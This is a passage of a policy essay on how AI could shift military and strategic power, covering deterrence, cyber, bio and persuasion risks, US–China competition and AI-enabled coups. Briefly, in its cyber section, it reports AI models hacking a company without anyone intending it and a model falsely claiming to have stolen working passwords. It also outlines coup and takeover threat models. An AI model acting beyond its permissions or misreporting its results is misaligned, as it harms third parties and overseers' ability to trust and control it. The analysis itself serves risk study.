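This restraint could fail. Leaders have started wars on bad estimates, and one who expected to be attacked soon might act on much less than certainty. The moral barrier could also get lower. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could use small warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

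An attacker could get its way by threat alone only if the rival believed the threat, and the rival would also know that the attack had never been tested. To make the threat convincing, the attacker might have to reveal how it finds submarines, which would help the rival hide them.

### Autonomous weapons and faster command

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A state with much better AI might be able to defeat any of the others by conventional means, unless a nuclear power protected them. Such a state could build autonomous weapons, such as drones that find and attack targets without a human pilot, in numbers that no army could match with trained soldiers. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia.

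Drones helped the attacker in one of those cases and the defender in the other. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. If only one side has it, the effect could be much larger. A state that could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications would have a great advantage, at least for a short time.

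Drones could also help one state disarm another. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, and an attacker might try the same against bombers or garrisoned missile launchers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous attacks on nuclear sites could prompt nuclear retaliation.

AI can also speed up command by sorting reports, suggesting targets and coordinating large numbers of machines. A force that decides in seconds could beat one that takes an hour to react. But a nuclear-armed state losing that quickly might use its nuclear weapons earlier, or give local commanders permission to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adds that faster systems leave leaders less time to check whether a warning is real. A state would therefore still need to disarm a nuclear rival before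 trying to conquer it, however large its conventional advantage.

### New weapons from automated research

The last possibility is that AI invents a weapon that makes nuclear deterrence irrelevant. Jim Mitre of RAND put "wonder weapons" first among five problems he described to the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers.

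*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, explains how AI might produce a breakthrough in codebreaking. It estimates that a small team of experts spends about a million dollars to develop one long-shot idea for breaking codes. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Each AI idea would then cost about 30 cents, so it could be three million times less likely to work than the experts' idea and still be worth trying.

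This works only when answers are easy to check. The Los Alamos group's examples include code-breaking algorithms, explosive charges and methods for identifying undersea vehicles. A computer can verify a code-breaking algorithm in moments. It can also test a submarine detector on recorded sonar, but the results may not hold for submarines not in the recordings.

For most weapons, a state that has a design still has to build factories, obtain materials, test prototypes, mass-produce the weapon and train people to use it. AI can shorten some of this by planning production, running simulations and writing manuals, but it can't make metal fatigue faster in a test, and ocean trials would still take time. Even if AI had designed the first Columbia-class submarine instantly, building it would still take eleven years.

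Robots might eventually build the factories much faster. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long particular technologies would take to develop with abundant AI researchers. The only public attempt Epoch AI knows of, by Damon Binder, concerns solar power rather than weapons. Binder found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double a simple solar power system within weeks. If missile or satellite factories could grow that fast, eleven years would be a poor guide. Until someone does similar work for weapons, there is little basis for confident claims that AI will or won't produce a decisive one within a year or two.

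Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the satellites, interceptors and missiles for a disarming strike. With today's seven-month gap between American and Chinese AI, the follower would match the AI the leader started with well over a year before the leader finished building. The plan could therefore work only if the lead grew or the leader could protect it, and if the follower did nothing about thousands of new satellites.

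A state could get better at finding a rival's weapons without building new factories. Winter-Levy notes that it could use better AI to analyse the images and signals it already collects, and its rivals might not know that anything had changed. If AI progress were very fast, one state could briefly be able to find most of its rival's mobile launchers before the rival knew it had to move them differently. Even then, he expects testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow the attacker down. Submarines would probably still be hard to find, because software can't recover a signal that no sensor has picked up.

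## Which single capabilities could cause a catastrophe?

Someone who only wants to do enormous damage may need just one crucial capability, whereas disarming a nuclear rival takes many at once. Sotala argues that such a capability could emerge long before superintelligence, even in a narrow system. To provide a major strategic advantage (MSA), it would have to be strong enough to kill about ten million people despite the world's defences.

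### What help with a few steps is worth

An attack usually takes several steps, and AI helps with some more than others. Suppose there are five steps, and a group without AI has a 20% chance of completing each one. AI then raises the chance to 80% for three steps that mainly take knowledge, but does nothing for two that take equipment and practice. These numbers are invented, but they show how the odds move:

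| Situation | Chance that one group succeeds | Chance that at least one of 50 groups succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| AI helps with three steps | 2% | 64% |
| AI helps, but a new defence makes one of the three hard again | 0.5% | 23% |

AI makes each group 64 times as likely to succeed, but each still fails 98% of the time, so most of the danger comes from the number of groups that try. If one of the physical steps has only a 0.1% chance of success, however, the chance that any of the 50 groups succeeds is only about 0.5%, even with AI. The most useful evidence about a capability is therefore evidence about the step where attackers usually fail.

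### Cyberattack

AI can search software for flaws, write programs that exploit them, and carry out an intrusion with little human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

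By September, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a model could reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

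Attackers already use these abilities. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had intended them to. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This second incident is a small example of Sotala's original concern, that an AI system could do damage with one strong ability and no human attacker.

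States and criminal gangs can already carry out serious cyberattacks, so the main change from AI is that less skilled people will be able to as well. Keeping the strongest models away from the public delays this, but perhaps by only six or seven months, which is how far Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they were particularly worried about hospitals and water treatment plants. Intelligence agencies gave a similar timescale in a joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

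No cyberattack so far has killed anywhere near ten million people. NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, but it killed few people, if any. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, discusses AI incidents costing millions to billions of dollars and judges that all would fall well below a national or global catastrophe. But those scenarios are modelled on past accidents, disasters and cyberattacks, so they can't rule out something much worse. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, imagines a virus that spreads through AI systems embedded across the economy and cuts tens of millions of people off from their money and essential services.

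A cyberattack would probably kill millions only if it cut off power, water and medical care in many places for weeks, with repair crews unable to restore them. An attacker whose AI was far better than the defenders' might manage this. But cyberattacks seem more likely to help an attacker gain power in another way, for example by stealing a rival's AI model or disrupting the rival's nuclear command.

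### The code-breaking discoveries of 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. Someone who could solve them could read private messages and forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview and published in July 2026. Neither attack affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

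*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, made this public on 2 December. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing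 unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

They did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses of several security experts, who mostly suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web.

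By then, the government had reportedly tried to slow the research. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances and give it a first look at important findings (Reuters story carried by Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). According to an earlier report, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports*).

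The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026), supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she thinks that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article approvingly. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view is common among cryptographers.

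Whether a pause helps depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, but both had some of the strongest models in the world. One of Reuters' sources said the pause delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. The pause would then have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field, or less than a third if the lead is seven months, which is Epoch AI's average.

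For a while, private companies probably had a capability that most governments lacked. The American government may have had it too, since Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. But the government learned what the companies could do because they told it. A less scrupulous company could have kept quiet, used its own computing power for an attack, and perhaps read the messages of its rivals or of governments. Pimpale would call this a covert capability, since it loses much of its value when the victims change their encryption. It would not kill anyone by itself, and it might not have stayed exclusive for long, since another company was making similar discoveries. But even a few months of reading other people's secrets could help someone trying to gain power in another way.

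### Biological weapons

A biological attack is the clearest path to ten million deaths because a disease can spread without further effort from the attacker. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a deliberately designed disease could be worse.

AI mainly adds knowledge. In a trial Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, but Anthropic responded to the result by releasing the model with stricter safeguards. AISI found that novices were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI and the internet as with the internet alone.

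Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as a plan. The best evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting laboratory tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to make a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

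The trials' results are consistent with each other if AI helps a lot with the steps that require knowledge and only a little with those that require hands-on skill. This is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but much less so about novices in late 2026, because the models have improved greatly in between. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might lack only some specialist knowledge.

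Groups have failed at these practical steps before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths, though it did kill people with a chemical weapon. States are far more capable, and the Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme. But a state has little reason to release a contagious disease that would also kill its own people, unless it could protect them first. The most likely users of such a weapon are therefore a small group that wants mass death, a state that is desperate or careless, or an AI system that could survive without people. The AI system would still need people or robots to do the laboratory work.

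A far smaller actor could plausibly gain a major strategic advantage (MSA) from biological weapons than from nuclear weapons. Martin ranks biological weapons and cyberattack as the most worrying AI-enhanced weapons in the near term, ahead of drones and automated weapons research, but acknowledges that the scores behind the analysis are based on intuition.

### Mass persuasion

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive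 setup shifted people's agreement by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. It worked by filling conversations with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

An actor would not need the best model for this. With the right training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which was then one of the leading commercial models.

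Changing votes is harder. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for a candidate before the 2024 US election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That shift was several times the measured effect of typical campaign advertisements, but too small to turn most opponents into supporters.

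In both studies, the participants had agreed to have the conversation. Outside an experiment, the persuader has to get people's attention first, and opponents can use AI to argue back. Getting attention is easier for a company whose assistant people already consult every day, or for a government that controls the media and can silence its opponents.

Persuasion cannot kill ten million people directly. It could help someone win an election, prepare a coup or build support for a war, and the deaths would then come from weapons that others already had. Persuasive AI could also help terrorists recruit people with technical skills for mass-casualty attacks, as in one of Martin's scenarios. We can't learn much about this risk from experiments that measure average opinions. If AI could persuade one person in a million to join such a group, a country of 300 million would supply 300 recruits, but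 a study of 77,000 people would probably not include any.

### Why software is easier to defend than people

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, and the companies that build it can give them access first. OpenAI did this by limiting Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Automated repair is also improving. In the 2025 final of a competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

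A more ambitious defence is formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. For seL4, a small operating system core, researchers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof to cover fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Few programs are worth that much work, but AI that is good at mathematics could greatly reduce the human effort. A proof still can't cover a property that nobody specified, or prevent an employee from giving away a password.

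Once someone has written a fix for a piece of software, it is easy to copy, but getting people to install it takes time. If 90% of a million vulnerable machines have the fix after three months, an attacker still has 100,000 to choose from. Some may be in hospitals or water plants that can't easily shut down for an update. The NSA warns that some devices might need new hardware to get post-quantum protection. It adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new encryption can't protect the data they already have.

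Even so, the timing may be fortunate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at code-breaking just as the world is choosing new codes, so experts can discard weak candidates before everyone depends on them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended.

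Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than patching software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. Making and distributing billions of doses took longer still. Several governments and drug companies want to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. In that time, an outbreak that doubled every five days would grow from one case to about a million, although real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give the injections.

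A biological attack is easier to stop in advance than a cyberattack, because the attacker needs materials, equipment and skill, and suppliers can watch for suspicious orders. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen the sequences customers order. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Screening is therefore one biological defence that can improve as quickly as software, but a determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't use it.

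Once an attacker releases a contagious disease, they gain the advantage for at least some months. Defences that work against many diseases, such as stockpiles of good masks and cleaner indoor air, would help most during that time, but governments have to pay for them before they know whether they will need them. According to Jackson, governments have a selfish reason to do so, because a country that limits the damage from AI incidents could eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI sooner.

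## What can stop a lead in AI from becoming dominance?

Dario Amodei argues that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the rest of the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He adds that if AI were powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could still control it.

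### From better AI to victory

Andrew Lohn divides the path to dominance through AI into four stages in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A country can fail at any of them. It has to develop better AI and then deploy it. The AI then has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and the country's leaders need a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into a win while an adversary tries to stop them.

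The battle of Crete in 1941 shows how a lead can fail to become dominance at the last step. British codebreakers had read German messages and knew where and roughly when paratroopers would land, but Britain still lost the island.

AI has too many uses to judge one by one, so Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Depending on the application, being better at AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. Simple contests show why the value of being better varies so much:

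| Value of being better | A simple contest | A possible parallel with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | A sprinter who is always 1% faster wins every race | Reading a rival's secret messages until it changes its codes |
| Substantial | A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% | Finding software flaws somewhat faster than the defenders do |
| Negligible | Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses | Better hacking tools against a network with no outside connections |
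| Counterproductive | In the game of chicken, a driver known to predict the other's moves loses | A disarming capability that leads a rival to launch on warning |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver can predict perfectly what the other will do, and both know this, the other can decide not to swerve. The driver with better information then has to choose between losing and crashing.

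Lohn expects AI to provide some decisive advantages, but only a few, because of bottlenecks, countermeasures and limits unrelated to AI. He also thinks a lead in AI may be too small and short-lived to provide many. He sorts theories of victory into six categories, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Dominance, which has been the main American approach to AI, means that the stronger side imposes its will and the weaker side can do little about it. Denial means preventing adversaries from reaching their goals, as the United States tries to do by controlling exports and protecting intellectual property. Cooperation means finding arrangements that benefit everyone, such as supply chains spread across partners.

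These theories require different degrees of superiority. A country can deny a rival some gains with a modest lead, or even from behind if it controls something the rival needs. Dominance requires much greater superiority, and a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) requires dominance over everyone at once.

### Four steps at 70%

If each of the four stages has a 70% chance of success, regardless of what happens at the others, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Each stage would need about an 84% chance of success to make the overall chance 50%.

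The stages are probably not independent, because one fact could affect all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable. If it does, each stage has a 90% chance of succeeding, and if it doesn't, each has a 50% chance. Each stage still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that all four succeed rises to 36%. If the stages always succeeded or failed together, it would be 70%.

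Success at one stage can also make the next one harder. A rival that sees new AI-guided weapons in service can hide its forces, copy the weapons or look for allies. If the chance of success were 70% at the first of four stages and fell by ten percentage points at each later stage, the chance of succeeding at all four would be only about 8%.

A leader can also try several applications of AI. If it tries five, each with an independent 24% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. This is a good reason to expect AI to give somebody a large advantage somewhere, but a weaker reason to expect a DSA. Winning a market or a cyber campaign leaves most of a rival's power intact. The five chances are also unlikely to be independent, because an army that is bad at deploying AI would probably fail at all of them.

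In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". If he is right about its capabilities, multiplying separate probabilities is misleading, because the same system could develop the weapons, plan their deployment and anticipate the enemy's response.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* questions how much intelligence can achieve in war. It argues that even AGI would have no reliable way to reach computers isolated from other networks. It also argues that defenders on the ground can disperse, take cover and give up territory to gain time, and that no amount of reasoning can get around a well-prepared defence. The point about networks is a little too strong. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's isolated nuclear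 facilities, probably on USB drives, though the attack took years of work and Iran repaired the damage.

The Gulf War of 1991 is the usual example of technology deciding a war. An American-led coalition defeated a large Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours and lost only a few hundred people. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions. If so, better technology helps far more against a badly prepared enemy than against a competent one. China would presumably prepare better than Iraq did, and it has nuclear weapons.

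### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of China's lag in AI models vary a lot. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, but Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even though the United States tightened its export controls on chips over the same period.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it says is comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

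All these figures compare released models. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its models at once, a seven-month gap between releases means an eleven-month gap in what the two companies can do. The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 came from unreleased models, so this delay matters most for the most dangerous capabilities. A test can also make the gap look too small if both countries' models score close to 100%, because it can't show which is better at harder work.

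The American lead in computing power is much larger. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, and Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts China's share at 15%. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The size of the biggest site matters most for training a very large model in one place. A country can run copies of a finished model in many smaller data centres, so the national total is a better measure of its capacity to run them.

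China has plenty of electricity, and its main problem is chip supply. Epoch AI found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. But in December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That is evidence that Huawei's chips can run a modern model for customers, which is easier than training a new frontier model.

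China is ahead by some measures of use. Asia Society reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter's April 2026 leaderboard were Chinese. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models. Its customers can switch models easily and many care a lot about price, so the leaderboard probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use.

American companies use Chinese models too. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) says that American executives barely noticed Chinese models before 2025, and that Airbnb and Coinbase now use them. The Record reported in November that the Republican chairs of two House committees had also named DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and had warned that removing the models later would take years.

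### Why the measures disagree

A leader's advantage from AI depends on how good its models are, how much computing power it has, and how much of that computing power it puts to productive use. Suppose the leader's AI does 1.5 times as much useful work per chip as its rival's, and the leader has five times as many chips. If both put the same share of their chips to productive use, the leader would get 7.5 times as much work from AI. But if the leader uses only 10% of its chips productively and the rival uses 50%, the leader would get only 1.5 times as much.

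In this example, the rival is far ahead in use and the leader is far ahead in chips, so looking at either figure alone would be misleading. Which figure matters more depends on how quickly each can change. If the leader could raise its use to 50% within a year, its large stock of chips would soon be decisive for total output. If that took twenty years, the rival would have time to build more chips.

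The United States and China also have somewhat different goals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. But Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry focus on efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products, partly by choice and partly because they lack chips and capital. China is also trying to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Denying a rival chips can therefore slow it down for some years but leave it less vulnerable afterwards.

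### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models can spread more easily than most military technology. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and can't take them back. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. An advantage based only on having a better model can therefore last only until the best open-weight model catches up.

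AI capabilities can spread through commercial products as well as through publication. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, writes that the American military builds on the same frontier models that companies sell to the public. Its adversaries can therefore train their own models on the commercial model's answers, a technique called distillation, without breaking into military systems. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) predicted a similar spread. Because AI is also useful for shopping, farming and trading shares, commercial advances would reach armed forces around the world more quickly than advances in stealth technology, which has only a military purpose.

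The Free Press regards this copying as theft that undermines American investment. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres, chips and computing power in 2026, and need to earn enough from it to pay for the next breakthrough. If cheap copies push prices down, the leader could lose its ability to stay ahead.

Downloading an open-weight model does not give a follower the chips to run it. If the leader has a hundred times as many chips as a small country, it can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model. The follower also doesn't gain the developers' experience, which it would need to build a better model. Open-weight models are therefore a much stronger check on a leader whose advantage is one clever system than on one whose advantage is the quantity of AI labour it can use. They also make some crucial capabilities available to small groups, so they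 could make a major strategic advantage more likely even as they make a decisive strategic advantage less likely.

### How a leader could lose power

*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. It offers a framework for explaining how either government might gain or lose power and influence.

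Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win, and they divide the competition into five races. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the AI technology that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom. A country could win the race to innovate and still lose influence overall, for example if mass unemployment turned its voters against AI or if most other countries built their industries on its rival's cheaper models.

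A government's relations with its own AI companies are another weak point. Segal argues that the leading laboratories have become powers in their own right. They understand the technology better than regulators do and spend far more on it. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 3% of what private investors had put into American AI in 2024. The companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from computing power or models during a tax dispute.

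Even the strongest state can have trouble getting its AI companies to cooperate, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 shows. They disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. At the time, American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran. When analysts say that "the United States" leads in AI, they are counting the government together with several companies that may not do what it wants. The government could probably force a company to cooperate in an emergency, but it would be harder to force the company's researchers to do good work.

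China has tried to avoid this problem with "military-civil fusion", a policy for moving technology from companies to the armed forces faster. The policy gives the state more control over Chinese companies, though they have fewer chips.

### Does adoption decide who becomes powerful?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power by spreading through a whole economy, which takes decades. He thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. Germany led the world in the new chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading better machine tools and production methods across many industries, which it could do because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.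 On this view, having enough people who can put AI to work in hospitals, factories and offices matters more to a country than having the best laboratory.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains the delay between an advance in AI and its effects. It separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they had rebuilt their layouts around many small motors, which took about forty years. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, people have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, however capable it is.

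Armed forces have the same problem. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy already led the world in battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them (CNAS, 2018). The United States and Japan realized that carriers could serve as floating airfields. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) find that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

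CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear that China has an advantage in spreading AI, which would matter if adoption decides the outcome. The Chinese government's August 2025 directive on "AI Plus" does not guarantee adoption, though Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls it the country's most comprehensive plan yet for developing and deploying AI.

The main reply to Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike earlier technologies, could install itself. It could rewrite a company's software, reorganise its work and train its staff, whereas an electric motor can't redesign a factory. RAND contrasts a "Tool World", in which AI only helps people, with an "Agent World", in which it can do whole tasks on its own and copy itself. The historical record is a good guide to the Tool World but a much poorer one to the Agent World.

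Suppose the leader gets a certain kind of AI today and needs ten years to spread it through its economy. The follower gets the same AI seven months later but needs only six years. The follower finishes almost three and a half years earlier, so Ding's view is right in this case. Now suppose AI makes adoption ten times faster in both countries. The leader finishes after 12 months and the follower after about 14. The seven-month lead in models, which hardly mattered before, now decides who finishes first. The two countries would finish together if AI made adoption about seven times faster.

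A tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve across a whole economy. If AI made 60% of the work of adoption ten times faster but could not speed up the other 40%, consisting of construction, safety trials and winning people's trust, a ten-year process would still take 4.6 years. AI would have to speed up nearly all of the work before the total fell close to a year.

But some routes to a DSA don't require adoption across a whole economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day the model finishes training, and an intelligence agency can use one to search data it already has. Adoption is fastest in small organisations that control their own computers and answer to few people. Delays in adopting AI in hospitals and factories would therefore barely slow an intelligence explosion, though they would slow almost everything a country might want to do with the resulting AI in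 the physical world.

Governments have to bet on whether AI breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy before they know the answer. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that people who put frontier research first usually assume they will, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Timing is the hardest part of gaining a DSA. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, so unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

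## How could a small group use AI to take control of a state?

A group can gain great power with much less work by taking over a state that already has it. A group that seized a nuclear-armed state would immediately have a major strategic advantage (MSA). If that state also led in AI, the group would inherit its chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

Takeovers like this are difficult because rulers need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to give up power because so much of society was unhappy with it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing these people. They have in mind AI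 that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to do everything a soldier does, which no robot can do yet.

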